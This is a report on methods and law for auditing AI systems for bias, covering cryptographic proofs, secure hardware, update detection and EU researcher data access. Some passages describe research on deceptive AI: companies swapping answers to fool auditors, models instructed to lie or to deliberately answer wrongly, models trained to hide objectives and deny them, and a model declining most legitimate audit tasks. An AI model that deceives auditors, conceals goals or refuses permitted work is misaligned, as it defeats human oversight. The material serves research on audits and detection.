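Companies can also prove how they trained a model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) puts the cost of this proof at $2,417 for one small image classifier. A complete audit also requires evidence that the input data were valid.

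### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated, encrypted area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip then signs a report identifying the software it ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test a model without showing the auditor its weights or showing the company the test questions. If the company also runs its public service on such hardware, users can check that each reply comes from the audited model.

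The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's secure hardware. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with $2.61 on ordinary processors and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The secure version therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's summary gives this overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure compares ordinary processors with graphics processors. If each CV takes 1,000 tokens, processing 940 CVs on the secure hardware would cost about $55 and take six days, while a graphics processor would do it for about $1 in an hour and a quarter. The researchers expect graphics processors with security features to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

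The auditor and the company both have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the chip's signature depends on keys that ultimately come from the manufacturer. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require this trust, but they are much slower for large models.

Most of the guarantees about bias, including the detection figures for hidden queries, the tests with secret examples and FairZK's limits, apply only to systems that make yes-or-no decisions. OATH needs a score that the company turns into such a decision by applying a cut-off. Godinot and colleagues expect their results to extend to systems with several possible outputs. For a chatbot that writes free text, proofs and secure hardware can establish which model wrote a reply, but the auditor still has to decide how to score the reply for bias.

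### What an audit proves after an update

Even genuine answers apply only to the version of the system that gave them. Yan and Zhang's manipulation-proof estimates can remain valid after an update, but only if the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that this condition does little to limit later changes if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any data. For yes-or-no decisions, no method of choosing queries then limits those changes better than random sampling. The answer for one profile reveals nothing about the others, so an auditor who has queried 940 of 10,000 possible profiles has no guarantee about the remaining 9,060.

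Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, let the model change more freely. The company tells the auditor what kinds of model it might adopt, and the auditor uses the current system's decisions to work out which of those models would have the same gap. The auditor finds one such model in the "weak" version and all of them in the "strong" version. With the full set, the company knows which updates would preserve the audited gap. The auditor would still have to check that the company deployed one of them.

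This can require a lot of data. If the company lists 1,000 possible models and the auditor wants to be 95% sure that the error is below 5 points, the paper's formula for the weak version gives about 86,000 records. That is a rough worst-case limit, and a real audit may need far fewer. If the list of models is infinite, the number of records needed depends on how many different patterns of decisions the models can produce across the two groups. Ajarra and Basu prove that no number of records is enough for a family of models with infinite VC dimension.

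The paper tests the method on COMPAS and on student grades, replacing a simple model with a small neural network or a set of decision trees. With 1,000 records, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points for COMPAS and 0.8 for the student data, although the paper's text says the error was below the half-point tolerance. The guarantees for this gap again cover yes-or-no decisions, and the paper leaves language models to future work.

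### The cost of repeated audits

If nobody has cleared an update in advance, the auditor has to notice it and test again. Detecting these updates is now very cheap for language models offered over the internet. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" every hour and record the probabilities it assigns to the next token. A year of this costs $0.14 per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. They tracked 189 services for more than four months and found on average 2.2 changes per service per year at one provider, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. Only 23% of the services they could reach through a large marketplace return these probabilities.

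In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model by using prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model alters which one appears. This method needs only the model's ordinary output and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods with the same access. They tried it on 131 services. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) test whether a service runs the model it advertises, but the auditor has to run an authentic copy for comparison.

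These methods detect a change without showing whether it affected bias. New hardware or a software fault can also trigger them, so some of the audits they prompt will find nothing.

Each new audit needs its own sample. If a system is updated twice a year, an auditor would test three versions in the first year and send about 2,820 queries instead of 940. Repeated audits also produce more false alarms, as testing many groups does. Over ten audits of a system with no real gap, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Applying the same correction as for many groups raises the sample needed to detect the 8-point gap to about 790 people per group in every audit.

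An auditor who writes the queries can easily send more of them, but one who relies on records has to wait for more real decisions. If the developer in the hiring example updates the software after every hiring round, no version will have enough records for an audit.

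## Experiments that vary the auditor's access, data and computing power

An auditor who needs another 940 queries after every update might prefer to ask the company for something else, such as access to the model's internals. To test whether that would help, researchers build models with known faults, give auditors different levels of access, and compare the auditors' results.

### Finding combinations that work equally well

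Goyal and colleagues vary three resources at once: access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, the small neural network that does the auditing. Their method has four main steps:

1. Choose what the auditor should measure, such as the demographic parity gap, and how to score the auditor's answers.
2. Train a probe for every combination of the three resources. Each probe learns from cases whose true answers the researchers know, then faces cases it hasn't seen.
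3. Try several probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
4. Plot the scores and draw lines through the combinations that score the same, like contour lines on a map.

If a line of equal score joins "many queries, little access" to "few queries, full access", the auditor can trade queries for access. If the line runs parallel to the access axis, extra access doesn't improve the audit. A better auditing method might score higher with the same resources, so each score is a minimum for what those resources allow.

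At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's prediction. The next levels add the raw score behind the prediction and then the values in the model's hidden layers (the intermediate steps of its calculation), starting nearest the output. No level includes the weights, which would let the auditor run the model on any number of inputs and so remove the limit on queries.

### Gaps between groups

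Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data to test how well auditors estimate a demographic parity gap. Each classifier takes a yes-or-no protected attribute and four other numbers as inputs. They rewarded or penalised unequal treatment during training to produce a wide range of gaps. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and ran the final test on 253 others. Each estimate used 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries, half from each group.

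More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access by only 1 to 3 points. With 100 queries and a large probe, yes-or-no predictions alone gave fairly accurate estimates.

Access matters so little here because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Suppose an auditor samples 50 men and 50 women, and the true selection rates are 30% and 22%. The standard error of the gap is 8.7 points, all of it due to which 100 people the auditor happened to draw. Seeing the hidden layers for those same people can help only by letting the auditor guess how the model would treat everyone else. Sampling 400 people instead halves the standard error.

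The benefit of a larger probe is harder to interpret. The probe receives every query and the distance between every pair of queries, which comes to 5,450 numbers for 100 queries. The smallest probe that can take that many inputs has hidden layers one neuron wide, so part of the benefit comes from removing this bottleneck in the design. An auditor could also subtract one group's average from the other's, which needs no probe. A large probe takes little computing time. A typical run, which trained probes for all five levels of access, took 10 minutes on four graphics processors, or 54 minutes with 100 queries.

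Real audits are harder than this experiment. The probe was always given each person's group, and it was trained on more than a thousand similar classifiers with known gaps, which no auditor of a commercial hiring tool has. The contour charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination, and 100 queries is far fewer than the 940 that the hiring example requires.

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) uses computing power to reduce the number of queries needed to audit a language model. The auditor uses a surrogate, a model that stands in for the one under audit, to get more information from each query. The method works best when the surrogate resembles the audited model. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with their aim of making audits affordable for independent evaluators, although switching to DistilBERT, a small language model, made only a marginal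 difference.

### Altered answers and lies

Access matters more when the auditor suspects the company of cheating. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more classifiers and simulated a company that answers some queries with the model's response to a similar person who got the opposite decision. They then tested how well the probe could detect these swapped responses. Its score is the probability that it rates a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

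With yes-or-no predictions alone, the probe scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A bare "yes" reveals nothing about the input that produced it. Averaged over all probe sizes and query numbers, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05, bringing the probe's score to about 0.69. Gains from more data levelled off at around 100 queries per model.

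An auditor needs more access when the company cheats more carefully. The researchers picked substitutes for whom the model's confidence was about the same as for the real person. When they dropped this condition and used the nearest person with the opposite prediction, the substitutes' scores were close to the cut-off, and an auditor could detect the substitution almost perfectly from the raw score alone.

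An auditor with black-box access can still catch altered answers by including queries with known answers, but this probe included none. The experiment also assumes that the company hands over the real internal values for the substitute. A company could try to invent values that match the query, though Goyal and colleagues expect values from several layers to be harder to fake than a single answer.

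They also tested lie detection, using four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The transcripts come from Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies. An instruction tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then separately asks whether a statement is true. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudges a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. The probe's input includes the question and the reply but not the instruction.

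A probe that learned from 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.92 on average. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers it scored 0.90, even though it also saw how probable the model had found each word of its reply. With the reply text alone it scored 0.86. The best audits needed both resources: 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer gave 0.98, and deeper layers added little. But the averages conceal large differences between models:

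| Model | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Gemma | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Qwen | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Access to the hidden layer had a large advantage over extra transcripts only for Qwen. For Mistral the extra transcripts helped more, and for Gemma the two helped equally. A rule that requires a fixed level of access would therefore suit some models better than others.

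The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a model deliberately picks a wrong option in a multiple-choice question because the user has stated a harmful purpose. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 in that setting, no better than guessing. Extra transcripts slightly lowered the average score on new kinds of lie.

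One likely reason is that the hidden-layer values contained traces of the instruction to deceive, which the researchers included when they reran the transcripts through the models to extract those values. A probe that had learned to spot the instruction would fail when a model lied without being told to. A detector trained on known forms of bias could have the same weakness.

### The dispute over black-box access

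In 2024 Casper and colleagues reviewed published research and made five objections to black-box audits. Auditors can't test every input, so they have to guess which ones matter. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately. The audits can produce misleading results, their explanations of a system's decisions are often unreliable, and their findings give little help in fixing faults.

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. She agreed that black-box auditors can't study a system's parts separately, explain its decisions reliably or say much about how to fix it, but denied that an audit should do any of these things.

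O'Neil replies that she deals with the number of possible inputs by using all the historical data she can get, rather than guessing, and looking at how the system treated actual people. Goyal and colleagues' results support her for average gaps, since data mattered more than access. But she gets those records from companies that agree to provide them or from regulators that insist on them, so she also has some of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. A researcher who can only send queries can't use her method.

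Part of the disagreement is about what an audit should find. Casper and colleagues are concerned with worst cases, such as a hidden trigger that makes a system misbehave on one unusual input. They point out that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can't prove that no such input exists. A random sample can still bound the average gap, because a fault that affects one applicant in 10,000 barely moves the average, but that bound doesn't help the affected applicant.

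### Looking for faults nobody has described

An experiment from 2025 supports Casper and colleagues. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked teams of auditors to discover a language model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while the team limited to sending queries did not. Because the successful team had both, the comparison can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. With so few teams, differences in skill could also have affected the result.

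Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. In each run, the agent made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

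The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, a black-box one in which a second model writes varied text openings for the target to continue. Without the second model, tools of this kind did no better than chat. Since the access was the same, the improvement must have come from sending more, and more varied, queries. Tools that read or altered the target's internals did worse than the best black-box tools, and one that pushed the target towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%.

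The internals may have contained at least as much evidence, which the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes underused a tool, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a correct guess. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might use the internal tools better. The gains from the black-box tools were large for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but largely disappeared for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The best tool sends raw text without chat formatting, which a company's public chatbot may not allow.

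Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, ran an experiment closer to a bias audit. They simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage and trained a small network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients. For this group, the network's predicted odds of death were about a fifth of those from a network trained on accurate records. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, then searched for groups with implausible predictions. With a tool for running calculations, it found the affected group in all six runs.

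Astra did as well with predictions alone as with the weights, but it needed a tool for calculating. When it had to read the weights as text, it became unreliable on a network with 3,457 of them. Without the tool, it also declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, mostly on the grounds that the question had no unique answer, until the researchers added a paragraph telling it to choose reasonable assumptions and state them.

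The auditor in this experiment could test even small groups, such as elderly women farmers, because it could invent as many patients as it needed. It also received exact risk scores and could send thousands of queries at almost no cost. A company that limits queries or returns only yes-or-no decisions would remove much of this advantage. Invented patients also can't show how many real people a fault affects.

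### When a test gives the wrong impression

Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination and still have biased reasoning. O'Neil answers that the reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes, preferably on a battery of tests. Under O'Neil's standard, the choice of tests matters a lot.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) tested how four language models judged the credit risk of 1,000 loan applicants. One black-box test stated the applicant's sex, and another gave a first name instead. The white-box test removed both and shifted the model's internal values along a direction that the model associates with femininity or masculinity. The table shows the difference in predicted "bad credit" rates, women minus men, in percentage points. A negative figure means that the model predicted bad credit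 more often for men.

| Model | Sex stated | Names used almost only by one sex | Internal values shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 (adapted for finance) | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

An auditor who only stated the applicant's sex would have found almost no bias in Llama 3.1. The white-box test revealed the bias, as did using names to signal sex, which requires no inside access. The result depended heavily on which names were used. When the researchers also included names with up to about 10% of holders from the other sex, the measured bias fell from 4.3 points to 1.3.

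The white-box test measures a slope, the change in the prediction per unit of shift, so its result is only roughly comparable with a gap between two groups. In a task about court verdicts, it put the racial bias of Saul, a legal model, at either 20 or 5 points, depending on which texts the researchers used to find the direction. The black-box tests were even less consistent. For Llama 3.1, stating the defendant's race lowered the conviction rate for Black defendants by 14 points relative to white ones, while changing only the dialect lowered it by 1 point. The white-box test measured an increase of about 3 points.

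Cyberey and colleagues treat their method's greater consistency as evidence for it. But a method can be consistently wrong, and nobody knows the true bias in the court task to check the results against. In real use, a model also receives applicants' and defendants' details as text, so a test with realistic text is closer to what happens to them.

### Explanations and repairs

Queries can reveal more about how a model works than either side of the dispute suggests, at least for models that use tables of data. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial and planted one fault in each of 24 copies. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models through queries alone. It wrote a formula to imitate each model's risk scores, and on average the formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the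 scores. When the researchers also let it see the weights of two networks, the figure for those two rose only from 94.7% to 95.1%. The formulas were hard to read, with a median of 128 terms.

Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, and the median run took 16 minutes. It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed, mostly because the problem was real but too small to count. In 15% of the checkable reports, the program couldn't find the described problem in the model. Someone has to sort through these reports, though the planted fault was listed first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. A script written for the task found all 24 faults without a failed report, but the people who wrote it knew which three kinds of fault to look for. The two networks with visible weights had no planted faults, so the study doesn't show whether seeing the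 weights helps an auditor find planted faults.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box findings mainly let a developer repair a model by retraining it on the examples it got wrong, which can leave the underlying problem in place. O'Neil thinks that repairs are an engineer's job, and that an auditor who also sold them would have an incentive to find problems, especially fixable ones. Her argument doesn't remove the need for access, because it concerns who should make the repairs. In Liu and Yang's simulations, repairing a network meant returning a corrected set of weights, which an auditor who could only query the network couldn't do.

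### Negotiating over access

Goyal and colleagues suggest that an auditor who can't get access to a model's internals could ask for more data or computing power instead. Companies may like this idea. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the EU in 2021, while lobbying on the AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check a system than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. The later experiments largely support Google's claim for average gaps between groups, if the auditor gets enough queries and the answers are genuine. An auditor who doubts that the answers are genuine has a stronger reason to ask for access to internals.

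A company could give auditors de facto white-box access over a remote connection, which would let them examine a model's internals without receiving a copy of it. Casper and colleagues also suggest giving auditors a mock model for developing tests before they run them on the real one, or hosting auditors at a secure site, as nuclear facilities do for international inspectors. Remote access is difficult to design because some values auditors might request could allow an outsider to reconstruct the model's weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting the company object to a particular request and having someone else decide whether to allow it.

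## Audits done without the company's permission

Auditors who can't or won't negotiate with a company have the same access as any customer, advertiser or user. They can pose as job applicants, copy public web pages, collect what real users see, buy test advertisements, or send paired inputs to a language model. A test can cost less than $10 or several thousand dollars. Each method misses something the company's records would show.

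### Fake applicants and fake accounts

Economists tested employers with invented applicants long before employers used AI. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs that had distinctively white or distinctively Black names. CVs with white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). A later team sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

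These tests need many applications because callbacks are rare. In the Boston and Chicago study, about 6.5% of applications with Black-sounding names got one. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a gap as large as the one in that study takes about 1,140 applications per group. Each needs a plausible CV and a working phone number or e-mail address, and each takes up the time of an employer who doesn't know the applicant is fictitious. The employer's reply also reflects both the software's decision and the recruiter's, so the auditor can't tell which produced a gap.

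Researchers can audit a website by recording what it shows to "sockpuppets", accounts that pose as ordinary users. Outsiders have found price discrimination in online shops and gender discrimination on job sites by watching how the sites respond to different inputs, according to Ali, Korolova and colleagues in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). But a new account lacks the years of history that a site holds on a real person, so the site may treat the two differently.

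### Scraping and donated data

Scraping means using a program to copy what a website displays. It costs little beyond a programmer's time, although the program may stop working whenever the site changes its layout. The program can copy every advertisement on a job site, but not records of who applied or whom the ranking software put last.

Users can also donate data by installing a browser extension that records what a site shows them, or by downloading their own records and sharing them. Diakopoulos considers donated data better evidence of how a feed treats people than data from simulated users. The auditor has to recruit the volunteers and protect their personal data, and people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. A panel also includes few viewers of any one ad. If an ad reaches one user in 1,000, a panel of 10,000 volunteers will include about ten people who saw it, which is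 too few to compare men with women.

### Paid test advertisements

Auditors can study how a platform delivers ads by buying some, because advertisers get a report on the whole audience each ad reached. Advertisers on Facebook choose a target audience, but Facebook decides which members of that audience see each ad. In 2019 Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook's decisions favour particular groups by running hundreds of ads with identical targeting and comparing the audiences. They spent over $8,500. Most ads had a budget of $20 a day, and the researchers usually stopped them after six hours.

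Facebook reports the sex of an ad's audience but not their race, so the researchers used location to infer race. Using North Carolina's public voter records, which include each voter's race, they uploaded a list of white voters from some areas of the state and Black voters from the others. They could then use Facebook's figures for each area to estimate how many white and Black people had seen the ad. They also used a second list with the areas swapped to control for regional differences. About 10% of the ad's delivery was to people outside the chosen areas, whose race remained unknown.

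In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber job ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi job ads. To look for the cause, the researchers made some images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but Facebook's software could still detect the picture. The audiences still differed according to the hidden image, which suggests that much of the skew came from Facebook's automated predictions rather than viewers' reactions. The audience for the same ad also varied with its budget, from over 55% male on the smallest budgets to under 45% male on large ones.

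These results come from ads that Ali and colleagues ran themselves. They had no access to other advertisers' data, so they couldn't say how Facebook delivers job ads in general.

In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department and agreed to bring the audience of each housing ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Meta voluntarily extended the system it uses for this to job and credit ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns the system on, and once without the label. They ran 36 such pairs for 24 hours with a budget of $20 per ad, so the main experiment cost at most $1,440 in advertising.

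In all 18 tests of race, the racial mix of the audience was more than 10 points from the estimated target when ads ran without the label, while the difference was always below 10 points with it. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers couldn't see Meta's target. They estimated it by averaging the audiences of the labelled ads, and those audiences were bound to be fairly close to their own average.

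Their other findings don't depend on that estimate. The system reduced the number of people an ad reached by about 10% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. It also seemed to do much less for job and credit ads, which Meta had added voluntarily. An ad for a hair product reached an audience that was 60% to 65% Black without a label, 55% to 60% Black when labelled as a job or credit ad, and 43% to 44% Black when labelled as a housing ad. The outside reviewer that checks Meta's compliance with the settlement couldn't have found these effects on cost, because it receives no cost data and runs no test ads.

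### Language models and applicants' names

Paired tests are far cheaper when a language model makes the decision. Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. They asked 14 models whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. A second test compared men's and women's names on 13 of the models, bringing the total to about 144,000 queries per model.

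GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. It also favoured men, by 1.9 points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and seven of these gaps stay significant after correcting for the 14 models tested. Of the 12 newer models compared by sex, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but only one of the models is from the older generation.

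The sample was large enough to detect very small gaps. The standard error for GPT-3.5-turbo was about 0.16 points, compared with 4.7 points for the 350 applicants in the hiring example.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues estimate that *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test made up of invented cases in hiring, lending and medical triage, costs less than $10 per model to run. They collected 7,909 decisions from four models, or about 2,000 each, which suggests a cost of at most half a cent per decision. At that rate, Gao and colleagues' 144,000 queries would have cost no more than about $700 per model.

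AgentFairBench also corrects a mistake in its earlier draft that other auditors could easily make. The benchmark tests each case with six names, covering three racial groups and both sexes, and measures the spread between the highest and lowest scores. Some of that spread can be random, because models don't always give the same answer twice. To account for this, the researchers first compared the spread with the difference between two repeated runs. The spread was 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of bias. But even if names had no effect, the spread of six scores would average about 2.25 times the difference between two.

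After correcting this, Morla and colleagues tested 34 combinations of model, task and instructions, and found a consistent effect of the names in four, all in hiring and none in lending or triage. Profiles with white men's names scored lowest in each of the four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. In one combination, the model advanced 50% of the applicants with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, an impact ratio of 0.77. That is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold, but it comes from only 24 invented profiles. The study also used only five names per group, and names signal social class as well as race.

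Alexander, Li and colleagues looked for bias beyond hiring in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026). They used a US government survey of how people spend their time to generate everyday decisions, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. They had GPT-5.4 play 20 invented people from each group, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology, and choose for them. They tried 804 combinations of an activity and one of these traits, and kept 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. They stopped adding cases when the cost became impractical.

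The researchers gave each combination up to four attempts, so chance alone could have produced up to about 150 cases. The other cases are harder to attribute to chance, but the researchers point out that a deliberate search for bias can't show how common it is. The test also measures how a model portrays members of a group, which may differ from how it treats them.

The researchers then paid 500 people $3 each to compare pairs of cases and choose which deserved review first. The resulting 8,010 judgements cost $1,500, plus any recruitment fees. Participants gave priority to cases with high stakes or broad relevance, but sometimes accepted a stereotype because it seemed realistic. In one case, the model's female characters were more likely than its male characters to set off a siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected to this portrayal of women as fearful, while another found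 it realistic.

Cheap access to a model doesn't give an auditor access to the products that companies build with it. Gao and colleagues wrote their own instructions and asked for one-word answers, whereas an employer's software may use other instructions. These details can change the result. Morla and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling models not to discriminate worked in bare test cases but failed once the researchers added realistic detail. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the test itself can affect the result about as much as the applicant's group does. Outsiders also often don't know which employers use which model. Raman, Shen and colleagues, in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025), want developers to disclose whom they supply.

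A lawsuit may reveal more about a system than an outside test, because plaintiffs can ask the court to order the company to hand over internal records. Gao and colleagues note that nearly all of the 500 largest US companies use Workday's screening software, and that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

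### Terms of service, bans and lawsuits

Many websites' terms of service forbid fake accounts and scraping. A company that discovers a test can close the auditor's accounts or sue. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that shared the political ads they saw. The ban also cut them off from Facebook's official tools for studying ads.

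Companies can also make data expensive. X, formerly Twitter, offered one level of access to its data for $5,000 a month, Bekavac and Palmieri report in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (2026). That is $60,000 a year, about seven times what Ali and colleagues spent on ads.

In the United States, researchers also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against unauthorised access to computers. If breaking a website's terms made access unauthorised, creating a fake profile could be a crime. Alan Mislove, one of Ali's co-authors, and a colleague challenged the law because they wanted to test job sites for discrimination. In 2020 a federal district judge in Washington concluded that their plans wouldn't violate it. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, and in 2022 the Justice Department said that creating fictional accounts on hiring,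 housing or rental websites wasn't enough by itself to justify federal charges.

A company can still sue an auditor for breach of contract. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that hiQ, a data company, had probably not broken the computer-crime law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. A lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ, an amount that could ruin a small research group. No US federal law gives researchers a general right to platforms' data, so even an auditor who is safe from prosecution can't make a company provide any.

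### The right to data in the European Union

EU law goes further for the largest online services. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data:

| | Public data | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profit bodies | Researchers at a research organisation who are independent of commercial interests and promise to publish their results |
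| Who receives the application | The platform | A national regulator, through an EU portal |
| What researchers can request | Posts and other information that the public can see | The company's own data, for instance on its recommendations and algorithms |
| Available since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |

Both routes require applicants to disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only what their research needs. Before applying for internal data, researchers must consider whether public data would be enough, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán.

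The research must also concern "systemic risks" in the EU. These include harm to fundamental rights, so discrimination can qualify. But the right applies only to services that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. The list of these services includes LinkedIn, and the European Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The right doesn't normally cover a bank's credit model or an employer's CV-screening software.

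Researchers who ask platforms for public data report unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026). Platforms have justified refusals by arguing that the project didn't exclusively study systemic risks in the EU. Regulators had received 49 applications for internal data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had obtained any of this data nearly seven months after applications opened, as Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

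Researchers must ask for specific data without knowing exactly what the company holds. Platforms publish catalogues of their data, but these needn't be complete, and researchers can request data that isn't listed. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) also describes a vicious cycle in which researchers need data to win competitive grants and need funding to get through the process of applying for data.

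### The case against X

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026). Failures to give researchers access to data accounted for €40 million of the fine, according to Bekavac and Palmieri. X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, imposed tight quotas and forbidden researchers to collect data themselves. The decision confirms that platforms can't reject applicants because of their affiliation or location, or use prices to restrict research, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

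Researchers have also gone to court to get data. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public data without quotas until 30 June. The group wanted to study risks ahead of the Hungarian elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, 2026). Other researchers can't yet count on the same result because, as Peers points out, the EU's courts haven't settled whether private parties can enforce the Digital Services Act against platforms.

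In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X promised eligible researchers free access, faster decisions and terms that don't forbid them to scrape public data. X has six months to carry out the plan, and an external audit will follow. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of its audit measures, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission clarified several points in response.

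Bekavac and Palmieri note that X hasn't promised not to block scrapers by technical means. The legal basis is still in dispute because X is challenging the fine in court. In September 2026 the US government announced it would join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The Commission has opened proceedings against other platforms and accepted commitments from AliExpress, an online marketplace.

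### Research data that differ from what users see

Researchers whose applications succeed may still get incomplete data. Bekavac and Palmieri's team ran sockpuppet accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election. They recorded every post the accounts received, then requested the same posts through the companies' research interfaces.

Instagram's data interface leaves out accounts with too few followers, and this rule alone excluded 49% of the posts that the sockpuppet accounts had seen. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. New posts can take up to four days to appear in the data interfaces, so stories that disappear after 24 hours never appear there.

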